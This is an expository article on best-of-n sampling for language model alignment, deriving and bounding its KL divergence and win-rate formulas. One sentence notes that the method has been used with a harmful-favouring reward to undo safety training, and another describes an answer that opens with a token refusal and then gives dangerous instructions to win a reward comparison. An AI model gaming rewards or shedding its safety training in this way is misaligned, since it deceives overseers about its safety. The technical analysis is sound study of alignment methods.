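# The KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n sampling: closed forms, proofs and exceptions

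## Best-of-n sampling and the two formulas

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a scoring function scores each answer, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Researchers also call this rejection sampling or reranking, and they describe its effect with two short formulas. The KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The win rate, n/(n+1), is the probability that a selected answer outscores an ordinary one. Both formulas are exact if scores never tie. Real text never quite meets that condition because a model can write the same answer twice, and the resulting error ranges from negligible to very large.

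### The procedure and the policy it creates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and samples from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This distribution over answers is called a *policy*, and the original model's distribution is the *reference policy* (or base policy). Best-of-n draws n answers independently from the reference policy, meaning that no draw influences another.

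The *reward* is the number the scoring function assigns to an answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, distinguish two sources for it. In tasks such as mathematics, a program can sometimes check the answer against a known result. Most tasks offer no such check, so the standard practice is to score answers with a learned reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a human would prefer. The two formulas hold even when the reward model is wrong, because they concern only the reward used to select the answer.

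The method is crude but works well. In a 2022 post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that WebGPT, its web-browsing question answerer, did better when the best of 64 answers was picked than when it was trained with reinforcement learning, though picking took more computation per question. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers picked by best-of-n, and other groups have used the method to undermine safety training, with a reward that favours harmful answers.

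Selection changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without changing its weights. Suppose a model has only two answers to a prompt, a plain one with probability 0.8 and a higher-reward one with probability 0.2. With n = 2, selection returns the plain answer only if both draws produce it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It returns the higher-reward answer with the remaining probability, 0.36. These new probabilities are the *best-of-n policy* for n = 2. At n = 1 the best-of-n policy is the reference policy, and as n grows the probability shifts towards the answers with the highest reward.

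### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts a number on that shift. For each answer, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. Then average over the answers of the new policy:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(y) × log [ new(y) / reference(y) ],

where the sum runs over all answers y. In the two-answer example this comes to 0.64 × log(0.64/0.8) + 0.36 × log(0.36/0.2), or −0.143 + 0.212 = 0.069. The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit that goes with it is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

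A special case in the OpenAI post helps in interpreting divergences measured in nats. If we sample from the model until an answer falls in a chosen set of acceptable answers, and keep that answer, the KL divergence from the model is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. A filter that accepts one answer in ten therefore has a divergence of log 10, about 2.3 nats, and a divergence of 1 nat corresponds to accepting 37% of answers.

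KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Work on best-of-n puts the new policy first and averages over its answers. In the example, averaging over the reference policy's answers instead would give almost the same value, 0.061. The gap is much wider for large n. With n = 64 and scores that never tie, the divergence is 3.2 nats in the usual direction and 58.8 in the reverse one, because the reverse average includes all the poor answers that best-of-64 almost never returns.

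### Why KL divergence serves as the measure of drift

People who align a model want to raise its reward without changing what else it can do. A common objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting a small divergence, which is that it implies the aligned model keeps most of the reference model's capabilities. Charts that compare alignment methods therefore plot reward or win rate against KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares best-of-n with three training methods in this way, on a safety task and a summarisation task.

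The most favourable evidence for KL divergence as a proxy comes from fine-tuning, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) first trained a small network on two image tasks, telling odd digits from even ones and recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured only on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models the figure was 71%. They also built training labels that reached full accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible divergence, and the network trained on those labels forgot the least.

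*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks, across its models, methods and datasets. In a linear fit, KL divergence would therefore account for about 27% of the variance. A comparison of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning also found cases where the larger divergence did not go with more forgetting.

Neither result carries over directly to best-of-n. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence with the reference policy first. In that direction, the divergence for best-of-64 is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.2 in the other. Best-of-n also doesn't make a model forget anything, since the weights don't change and the selection can be switched off. The KL divergence here measures a change in the answers people receive. Forgetting can occur only if someone trains a model to imitate the selected answers, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch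 (2024) do in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much the answers change. Gui and colleagues found that some trained models nearly doubled the average length of their responses, but their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect the large differences in length between models. In the experiments Gao, Schulman and Hilton report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect on the reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence can still serve as a limit on drift, which is its role on the horizontal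 axis of those charts.

### Win rate, percentile rank and ties

The *win rate* measures the gain from selection. One answer is drawn from the new policy and one from the reference policy, and their rewards are compared. A win for the new policy scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the win rate is the average score. Any policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself. In the two-answer example, the best-of-2 policy wins with probability 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288 and ties with probability 0.584, so its win rate is 0.288 + 0.584/2 = 0.58.

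One reason to report the win rate instead of the average reward is that the scale of a learned reward is largely arbitrary. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, and as Sriraman and Block point out, multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the choice among n answers unchanged. Any other transformation that preserves the order also leaves the choice unchanged, and it changes the average reward but not the win rate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that the order sometimes gives too little information. An answer that opens with a token refusal and then supplies dangerous instructions may beat one that supplies them directly, so the win rate would rise even though safety had barely improved. This is a fair objection to using the win rate as a goal, but the win rate is still suitable for describing best-of-n, since the procedure itself uses only the order.

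An answer's *percentile rank* is the share of reference answers that score no higher than it does. The plain answer in the example has rank 0.8 and the better one has rank 1. To account for ties, Beirami and colleagues average this share with the share that scores strictly lower, which gives adjusted ranks of 0.4 for the plain answer and 0.9 for the better one. For any policy and any reward, the new policy's win rate is the average of these adjusted ranks over its answers. Here it is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.58, as before.

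Two samples tie when they are the same answer or when they are different answers with the same reward. A *point mass* is a single answer, or a single reward value, that has positive probability. If an answer is a point mass, the model can produce it twice, which creates a tie. A *reward level* is the set of all answers that receive the same reward. For example, a grader who gives whole marks from 1 to 10 sorts every answer into ten reward levels, each of which may contain an enormous number of texts. A reward value can therefore be a point mass with high probability even if every text that receives it is unlikely.

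### The two formulas

The *KL formula* gives the divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy as log n − (n−1)/n, and the *win-rate formula* gives its win rate against the reference policy as n/(n+1). Gui and colleagues state both formulas, assuming that rewards vary continuously. Both follow from a short calculation about the largest of n random numbers.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Win-rate formula |
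|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 |
| 1000 | 5.909 | 0.999 |

The divergence grows slowly with n. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000. At n = 64, the divergence equals that of the filter described earlier when it lets through 4.2% of answers. The win rate rises quickly at first, then levels off near its maximum. Going from 64 draws to 1000 adds 2.7 nats of divergence but only 0.014 to the win rate.

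A win rate of 0.985 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it uses the same reward that selected the answers and compares them with a single ordinary draw from the same model. The win rate may be different with human judges, or on a benchmark that compares the selected answers with another model's.

Both formulas depend only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the reward. This is a large part of their appeal, because the KL divergence between two distributions over long texts is hard to estimate from samples, and the KL formula gives it with simple arithmetic. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used the formula to compute every best-of-n KL value in their study. Since neither formula depends on the prompt, averaging over any collection of prompts gives the same values.

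Both formulas depend only on n, so they can be wrong for particular models and scoring functions. If a model always gives the same answer, the best of 64 draws is that same answer. The true divergence is then zero and the true win rate is 0.5, but the formulas give 3.175 and 0.985. The same happens with any model if the scoring function gives every answer the same score and ties are broken at random. The error is smaller in the two-answer example, where the divergence is 0.069 nats, about a third of the formula's 0.193, and the win rate is 0.58 instead of 0.667.

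In all these cases, the formulas overestimate the true values. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier work took the KL formula as exact, and later proofs showed that it is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win-rate formula is an upper bound as well. The size of the overestimate depends on whether any single answer or reward value has a probability that is noticeable for the given n. As a rough guide, Beirami and colleagues multiply n by the reference probability of the selected answer. If the product is far below 1, the KL formula is close. If it is far above 1, the error can be large and can grow without bound as n increases. An essay with a probability of one in a billion causes no problem at n = 64, but a one-word reply with a probability of 0.3 already does at n = 4. The product depends only on the probability of a single answer,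 so it doesn't account for a coarse reward, which can give different essays the same score even when each essay is very improbable.

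## Scores that never tie: where both formulas are exact

If the reward distribution has no point masses, two draws tie with probability zero and both formulas are exact. The proofs take a few lines of calculus once we replace each answer's reward with its percentile rank.

### From rewards to ranks

If rewards vary continuously, the percentile rank of an answer drawn from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1. It falls below any u in that range with probability u, because the answers with rank at most u are the lowest-scoring share u of all answers. Continuity is needed so that such a set exists for every u. In the earlier example with two answers, the only possible ranks are 0.8 and 1, so no set of answers makes up the bottom 30%.

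The answer with the highest reward also has the highest rank, so the winner's rank is at most u only if all n ranks are at most u. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

n·u^(n−1).

An ordinary answer's rank has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u. With n = 4, answers at the top become four times as likely, answers at rank 0.9 become 2.9 times as likely, and median answers become half as likely. The probability is unchanged at rank 0.63.

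Counting gives the same factor. Any of the n draws could be the winner, which gives the n, and the other n−1 draws must all rank lower, which gives the u^(n−1). Gui and colleagues state this density assuming that no two answers share a reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, makes the same assumption when proving that the KL formula is exact. The counting argument shows that different answers may share a reward, as long as the chance of drawing two that do is zero.

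A similar count works for a finite batch of answers. In the OpenAI post on Goodhart's law, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao estimate how best-of-n performs without running it many times. They draw N answers, with N larger than n, rank them from 1 (worst) to N (best), and consider every possible subset of n answers. The answer ranked k is the best in a subset only if the other n−1 members come from the k−1 answers below it. With N = 100 and n = 4, the top answer is the best in 4% of the subsets, four times its share of the batch. The answer ranked 50 is the best in 0.47% of them, about half its share. The continuous formula gives nearly the same factors, 4 and 0.5.

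### The KL integral

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the winner's possible ranks:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × log[ n·u^(n−1) ] du.

The logarithm splits into log n + (n−1) log u, which gives two integrals:

KL = log n × ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) du + (n−1) × ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log u du.

The first integral is 1, because it adds up a probability density. The second is the average logarithm of the winner's rank. Since n·u^(n−1) is the derivative of uⁿ, integration by parts gives

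∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log u du = [ uⁿ log u ]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

Putting the pieces together,

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

### The win rate, proved twice

As for any policy, the win rate is the winner's average rank, and without ties the ranks need no adjustment:

∫₀¹ u × n·u^(n−1) du = n × ∫₀¹ uⁿ du = n/(n+1).

The second proof needs no integral. The n candidates and the opponent's single answer are together n+1 draws from the reference policy. These draws are *exchangeable*, which means that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each is the best with probability 1/(n+1). The opponent wins exactly when its answer is the best of the n+1, so the selected answer wins with probability n/(n+1).

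The same argument applies when the opponent uses best-of-m. Best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+m), the chance that the best of all n+m draws is one of its n. For example, best-of-64 beats best-of-4 with probability 64/68, or about 0.941, which is also the win rate of best-of-16 against a single draw.

### Why the distribution of rewards drops out

Neither the KL integral nor either proof of the win rate uses the distribution of rewards. Bell-shaped and heavily skewed rewards both turn into uniform ranks, and everything after that step is the same. Mroueh's derivation is a useful check because it starts from a particular skewed distribution, the exponential, with density e^(−x). The largest of n such values has density n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) × e^(−x), so the ratio of its density to that of a single value is n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1). Mroueh then substitutes u = 1 − e^(−x), the percentile rank of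 x, and arrives at the integral above.

The formulas would hold even if the scoring function gave every answer an arbitrary but fixed number on a continuous scale. They measure how strongly the procedure selects, but not whether the selection is useful.

### Why the divergence falls short of log n

Hilton and Gao mention log n as a natural first guess for the divergence, since best-of-n resembles taking the top 1/n of the distribution. A filter that kept only the top 1/n would multiply the probability of every surviving answer by n, so its divergence would be exactly log n. Best-of-n applies the full factor of n only to an answer at the very top. At n = 64, an answer that just makes it into the top 1/64 becomes only about 24 times as likely. In 36% of cases, the winner comes from below that cut-off, where the factor is smaller still.

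The exact KL divergence is smaller than log n by (n−1)/n. This gap is 0.5 nats at n = 2 and 0.98 nats at n = 64, and it never reaches 1. For large n the divergence is close to log n − 1, which is the divergence of a filter that keeps the top fraction of answers, about 2.7/n.

In the post, Hilton and Gao call the guess "roughly correct", which is fair only for large n. The guess is 3.6 times the exact value at n = 2, 31% too high at n = 64, and 10% too high at n = 60,000.

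### Fractional n and training targets

The calculation doesn't require n to be a whole number. For any real number τ of at least 1, τ·u^(τ−1) is a valid density, and the same steps give a divergence of log τ − (τ−1)/τ and a win rate of τ/(τ+1). With τ = 1.5, the divergence is 0.072 nats and the win rate is 0.6. Fractional values are useful for hitting a particular divergence. Best-of-6 has a divergence of 0.958 nats and best-of-7 has 1.089, so a divergence of 1 nat needs a τ of about 6.3.

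Beirami and colleagues use this extension to derive bounds, and they note that researchers also use it when training models to imitate best-of-n. They add that it may not be immediately clear how to sample from such a policy, since we can't draw a fractional number of answers. If we know the ranks, we can use rejection sampling, drawing one answer at a time and accepting an answer at rank u with probability u^(τ−1). This takes τ draws on average, but in practice we would have to estimate each rank from further samples.

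The density can also set a target for training. Gui and colleagues train a model on the best and worst of n answers to each prompt, and they need to know how far training should raise the odds of the best answer relative to the worst. Under the best-of-n policy, the logarithm of those odds rises by (n−1)(log u_best − log u_worst). On average this comes to

(n−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

For n = 8, the number used in the experiments, the target is about 18.1 nats. This calculation fixes the value of a setting in the training objective that users of a related method, IPO, normally have to tune by trial and error.

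### Other divergences

KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, which apply a function f to the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability and average the result over the reference policy. For best-of-n with continuous rewards, every f-divergence equals ∫₀¹ f(n·u^(n−1)) du.

KL divergence in the reverse direction, with the reference policy first, uses f(x) = −log x. The integral is then

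−log n − (n−1) × ∫₀¹ log u du = n − 1 − log n,

because log u averages −1 over uniform ranks. This is the source of the 58.8 nats quoted earlier for n = 64. The two directions differ so much because the average logarithm of the rank is −1/n for the winner but −1 for an ordinary answer, and both expressions multiply it by n−1.

The chi-squared divergence uses f(x) = (x−1)², and so measures the variance of the probability ratio across reference answers. Expanding the square gives

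∫₀¹ [ n²·u^(2n−2) − 2n·u^(n−1) + 1 ] du = n²/(2n−1) − 2 + 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

Mroueh derives these closed forms and several others. They are exact for continuous rewards, and Mroueh proves that they are upper bounds in more general settings.

| Divergence | Closed form | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KL | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.636 | 3.175 |
| KL, reverse direction | n − 1 − log n | 1.614 | 58.841 |
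| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.286 | 31.252 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.472 | 0.921 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.400 | 1.508 |
| Rényi, order α | log[ n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ] / (α−1) | 0.827 (α = 2) | 3.474 (α = 2) |

Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any one set of answers. For best-of-n, the set with the largest difference consists of the answers that selection makes more likely. At n = 64, these are the answers above rank 0.936. The reference policy produces one of these 6.4% of the time and best-of-64 does so 98.5% of the time, a difference of 0.921.

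The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α, and higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has grown most. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches log n, where n is the largest factor by which best-of-n sampling multiplies any answer's probability. The naive guess for the KL divergence, log n, is therefore the exact Rényi divergence of infinite order.

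How fast best-of-n seems to drift depends heavily on the measure. From n = 4 to n = 64, total variation roughly doubles, the KL divergence grows fivefold, and the reverse KL divergence grows 36-fold. Total variation can't exceed 1, so it has little room left to increase, whereas the reverse KL and chi-squared divergences keep growing roughly in proportion to n.

### Where the KL formula comes from

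Statisticians studied this kind of calculation well before anyone applied it to language models. They call the k-th smallest of n draws an *order statistic*, and the distribution the draws come from its parent distribution. The reward of a best-of-n answer is the largest order statistic. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004), in *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, examined the KL divergence between order statistics and their parent distribution, under the name discrimination information. Their main tool was the probability integral transformation, which replaces values with their percentile ranks. Salmasi and Yari (2015), in *Information Properties of Generalized Order Statistics and Renyie Information*, studied the KL and Rényi divergences for a broader class of order statistics.

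The reverse formula appears, as one term of a sum, in *On uncertainty and information properties of ranked set samples* (2013). Ranked set sampling is a way to choose which items to measure when ranking them is much cheaper than measuring them. A researcher draws n sets of n items, then measures the smallest item of the first set, the second smallest of the second set, and so on up to the largest item of the last. The KL divergence between an ordinary random sample and such a sample is the same for every continuous distribution:

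n(n−1) − Σ log[ i × C(n, i) ],

where i runs from 1 to n and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each set contributes n − 1 − log[ i × C(n, i) ]. The last set, from which the researcher takes the largest item, contributes n − 1 − log n, the same expression as in Mroueh's table.

The earliest language-model paper that Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh cite for the KL formula is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, drawing up to 512 summaries of a Reddit post and keeping the one with the highest reward. An appendix lists ten such policies, with divergences from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512. The caption gives the formula and describes the values as "computed analytically", but includes no derivation and no condition for the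 formula to hold.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled the summaries at temperature 0.7, which makes a model favour its likelier words. The formula measures the change from whatever distribution supplied the samples, so their values describe the shift from the model at temperature 0.7 rather than at the standard temperature of 1.

In an April 2022 post, Hilton and Gao present the formula as exact as long as the distribution "has no point masses". Beirami and colleagues write that the post's derivation leaves an assumption "implicit", but they are referring to a different condition, that every answer must be so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If δ is the probability of the most likely answer, they require n²δ to be far below 1. This is a condition for the formula to be a good approximation when point masses exist, as they always do in text. Hilton and Gao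 apply the formula to language models without explaining why it should still be nearly right, so the criticism is fair for the approximation, but not for exactness, since they state that condition.

That condition is also slightly too weak, because it should apply to the samples' rewards rather than to the samples themselves. Suppose we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and give it a reward of 1 if it exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. Each number has probability zero, but each of the two rewards has probability one half. Selection can at most double the probability of numbers above one half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693 nats, however large n is.

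## A fair coin: why the formulas are only upper bounds

The simplest model whose scores can tie has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Beirami and colleagues use this case to show that the KL formula is not always exact, in a paper posted in January 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Call the better answer heads, with reward 1, and the worse one tails, with reward 0. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n draws are tails, which happens with probability 2^(−n), so it returns heads with probability 1 − 2^(−n).

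Both answers have a reference probability of one half, so the divergence is

KL = 2^(−n) × log[ 2 × 2^(−n) ] + (1 − 2^(−n)) × log[ 2 × (1 − 2^(−n)) ] = log 2 − h(2^(−n)),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the *binary entropy*, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event of probability p is. For n = 2 the new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the sum is 0.25 × log 0.5 + 0.75 × log 1.5 = 0.131.

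Heads beats half of the ordinary answers and ties with the other half, so its adjusted rank is 0.75. Tails has an adjusted rank of 0.25. Averaging the two over the best-of-n policy gives a win rate of 0.75 − 0.5 × 2^(−n).

| n | True KL (nats) | KL formula | True win rate | Win-rate formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.800 |
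| 8 | 0.668 | 1.204 | 0.748 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 0.750 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 | 0.750 | 0.985 |

The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, the same ceiling as in the earlier example with two rewards. It reaches 96% of that ceiling by n = 8 and barely changes with further draws, while the KL formula grows without limit. The true win rate never exceeds 0.75, because even a policy that always returns heads ties with half of the ordinary answers. The win-rate formula never exceeds 1, so its error is bounded.

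One counterexample is enough to refute an equation, but showing that the error always has the same sign requires a proof. The proof starts from the probability of each answer under best-of-n.

### The probability of each answer

Suppose no two answers have the same reward. For an answer y, let F be the chance that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. F is the percentile rank of y, and F − F⁻ is the probability of y under the reference policy.

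The winner scores no higher than y if all n draws score no higher, which has probability Fⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the winner is y itself:

best-of-n(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

For the coin, this gives 1 − (1/2)ⁿ for heads and (1/2)ⁿ − 0 for tails, as before.

*BOND* (2024), which trains models to imitate best-of-n, reaches the result by asking which of the n draws wins. Answer y wins as draw number i if it appears there, the i−1 earlier draws all score lower, and the n−i later draws score no higher. Adding up the positions gives

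reference(y) × Σ (F⁻)^(i−1) × F^(n−i),

with i running from 1 to n. Since reference(y) is F − F⁻, this is the standard factorisation of Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. The sum also remains valid when different answers share a reward and the earliest of the tied draws wins.

When y is improbable, its best-of-n probability is close to n × F^(n−1) × reference(y), where n × F^(n−1) is the density from the continuous case. Gui and colleagues use this approximation to justify treating text as continuous. It fails for the coin because neither outcome is improbable. With n = 4, it gives heads a probability of 2, which is impossible, and tails 0.25 instead of 0.0625.

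### One picture for both bounds

We can arrange the answers from worst to best along the line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its reference probability. Answer y then occupies the interval from F⁻ to F. To sample from the reference policy, we draw a uniform random number and return the answer whose interval contains it. To sample from the best-of-n policy, we draw n uniform numbers and return the answer whose interval contains the largest.

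The largest number has the same density as in the case without ties, n·u^(n−1). The area under this curve over an answer's interval is the answer's best-of-n probability. Dividing that area by the interval's length, which is the answer's original probability, gives the factor by which selection multiplies that probability. This factor is therefore the curve's average height over the interval. When the answers are discrete, these averages form a step function that replaces the smooth curve.

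Take three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst to best, and let n = 4:

| Answer | Interval | Height of the curve, left to right | Average height | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Fair | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.048 | 1.157 | 0.347 |
| Good | 0.8 to 1 | 2.048 to 4 | 2.952 | 0.590 |

The staircase has a divergence of 0.560 nats and a win rate of 0.773. For the smooth curve, the values are 0.636 and 0.800.

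**The KL bound.** The KL divergence is the average of x log x over the line, where x is the height of the staircase or the curve. The function x log x is convex, which means that its graph bends upwards. *Jensen's inequality* states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. On an interval from a to b, therefore,

(b − a) × (average height) × log(average height) ≤ ∫ₐᵇ n·u^(n−1) × log[ n·u^(n−1) ] du.

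Summing over the intervals gives the true KL divergence on the left and the integral from 0 to 1, which is log n − (n−1)/n, on the right. The two sides are equal only if the curve is flat on every interval. For n of 2 or more it is never flat, so the formula is too large if even one answer has positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues also show that each interval contributes to the error the probability that the largest number falls in it, times the KL divergence between that number's distribution within the interval and a uniform one. For the coin with n = 2, the lower half contributes 0.048 nats and the upper half 0.014, which add up to the difference between 0.193 and 0.131. For large n, nearly all of the error comes from the upper half. The largest number tends to get closer to 1 as n grows, and the KL formula includes this change even though every number above one half gives heads.

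**The win-rate bound.** When ties count as one half, an answer's adjusted rank is the midpoint of its interval. The curve rises from left to right, so when the largest number falls in an interval, its average position is to the right of the midpoint. For the good answer in the table, the average position is 0.911 and the midpoint is 0.9. The largest number's average position over all intervals is n/(n+1). The true win rate is the average after each position is replaced with its interval's midpoint, which can only lower the result, so the win rate is at most n/(n+1).

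In the coin example, the loss comes from ties. With n = 2, the selected answer beats the opponent's with probability 0.375 and ties with probability 0.5. If the underlying uniform numbers decided the ties, the selected answer would win 58% of them, because it has the larger of two numbers and the opponent has only one. The total win rate would then be 0.667. Counting each tie as one half gives 0.625.

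This bound therefore depends on how ties are counted. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which puts the answer at the right end of its interval. They prove that n/(n+1) is a lower bound under this convention and an upper bound if ties count as losses. For the coin with n = 2, the formula gives 0.667, while the win rate is 0.375 with ties as losses and 0.875 with ties as wins. Comparing a measured win rate with the formula requires knowing which convention was used to measure it.

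Gui and colleagues also use Jensen's inequality to prove the KL bound, for a wider family of policies that weight answers by any increasing function of rank. The KL step holds whether or not the function is increasing. Only the win-rate bound with half-counted ties needs an increasing function, because it requires the average position to lie to the right of the midpoint.

### A proof through exponential variables

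Mroueh proves the KL bound using the *data processing inequality* rather than by looking at individual answers. This inequality states that applying the same operation to two random quantities never increases the KL divergence between their distributions. The operation can merge distinct values, but it can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

The first step is to generate each reward from an exponential random variable. For any reward distribution, some function T that never decreases turns such a variable into a reward with that distribution. T converts the exponential value to its percentile rank and returns the reward at that rank. Because T never decreases, the largest of n rewards has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of n exponential variables. This idea goes back to a 1953 paper by Alfréd Rényi.

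Mroueh calculated earlier that the KL divergence between the largest of n exponential variables and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Applying T to both variables can't increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between the reward of the best-of-n sample and the reward of a single sample.

The last step goes from rewards back to answers. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two answers share a reward, so that the reward identifies the answer, and that the number of possible answers is finite. They call these assumptions "fairly non-restrictive", while Mroueh regards the first as strong and rarely met in practice. Mroueh replaces it with the weaker assumption that a single random procedure can turn rewards back into answers for both policies. The procedure must produce answers with the reference probabilities when given ordinary rewards, and with the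 best-of-n probabilities when given winners' rewards. This means that selection must not change the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards.

This condition holds if we break ties at random or keep the earliest of the tied draws. It fails if we break ties by some other quality, such as brevity. If the reward is constant and ties go to the shorter answer, the answers get shorter while the distribution of rewards stays the same, so a bound on the divergence between rewards doesn't bound the divergence between answers. The KL formula is still an upper bound here, because we can rank answers by reward and then by brevity, and the interval picture applies to that ranking. The bound doesn't require unique rewards, which Mroueh rightly calls unrealistic.

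The use of the data processing inequality in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) links the two proofs. The paper places d equally likely answers at 1/d, 2/d and so on up to 1. Rounding a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 up to the next of these points gives a sample from the reference policy, and rounding the largest of n such numbers gives a best-of-n sample. Rounding merges all the numbers in an interval into one answer, and the resulting loss is the one that Jensen's inequality measures.

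The data processing inequality holds for all f-divergences and for the Rényi divergence, so their closed forms are upper bounds too. For the coin with n = 4, the chi-squared divergence is 0.766, while its closed form gives 1.286. The total variation is 0.438, compared with 0.472 from the closed form, and the reverse KL divergence is 0.725, compared with 1.614. Unlike the usual KL divergence, the reverse KL divergence is unbounded for the coin as n increases. It grows by about 0.35 nats with each extra draw, because tails becomes rarer under the new policy but still has weight one half in the average.

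The data processing inequality becomes an equality when the operation merges nothing, and T merges nothing if the reward distribution is continuous. Mroueh also requires the cumulative distribution of rewards to be strictly increasing, but the argument doesn't need this. If the cumulative distribution is flat over some range, no answer receives a reward in that range, and T jumps over it.

A language model's possible responses can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and their probabilities add up to 1. At least one response must therefore have positive probability, which violates the continuity condition. So the KL formula is strictly too high for every language model and every n of at least 2. Gui and colleagues still call continuity a mild assumption, because the probability of any one response is usually tiny.

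### Any rule that returns one of n samples

Both proofs assume that selection follows a fixed ranking. A rater who sometimes picks the worse answer doesn't follow one, and neither does a rule that adds noise to the scores. The KL formula is still an upper bound in these cases, as it is for every rule that receives n independent draws from the reference policy and returns one of them.

Let A be any set of answers, with reference probability P(A). A rule can return an answer in A only if at least one of the n draws is in A. The probability that it does so is therefore at most

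1 − (1 − P(A))ⁿ.

The argument doesn't depend on rewards, so it holds even if the selection rule is random, inconsistent or designed to choose badly. With continuous scores, best-of-n reaches the limit for every set of top-ranked answers, because it returns an answer from the set whenever the n samples include one.

To get from here to the KL divergence, divide each answer's new probability by its reference probability and sort the answers by this ratio, from largest to smallest. Lay them along the line from 0 to 1 in that order, and let w(t) be the ratio at position t. For comparison, let g(t) = n(1−t)^(n−1), which is the best-of-n curve read from right to left. The area under g from 0 to t is 1 − (1−t)ⁿ. The inequality above then means that the area under w up to any t is at most the area under g, while both total areas are 1. (At a point inside an answer's interval, the inequality follows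 from its two ends, because the area under w grows in a straight line there and the area under g bends downwards.)

Mathematicians describe this relation by saying that g *majorizes* w: it packs more of its total into the top positions. *Karamata's inequality* states that the average of a convex function, such as x log x, is then at least as large for g as for w. The argument for x log x is short. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

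∫ g log g dt − ∫ w log w dt ≥ ∫ (g − w)(1 + log w) dt.

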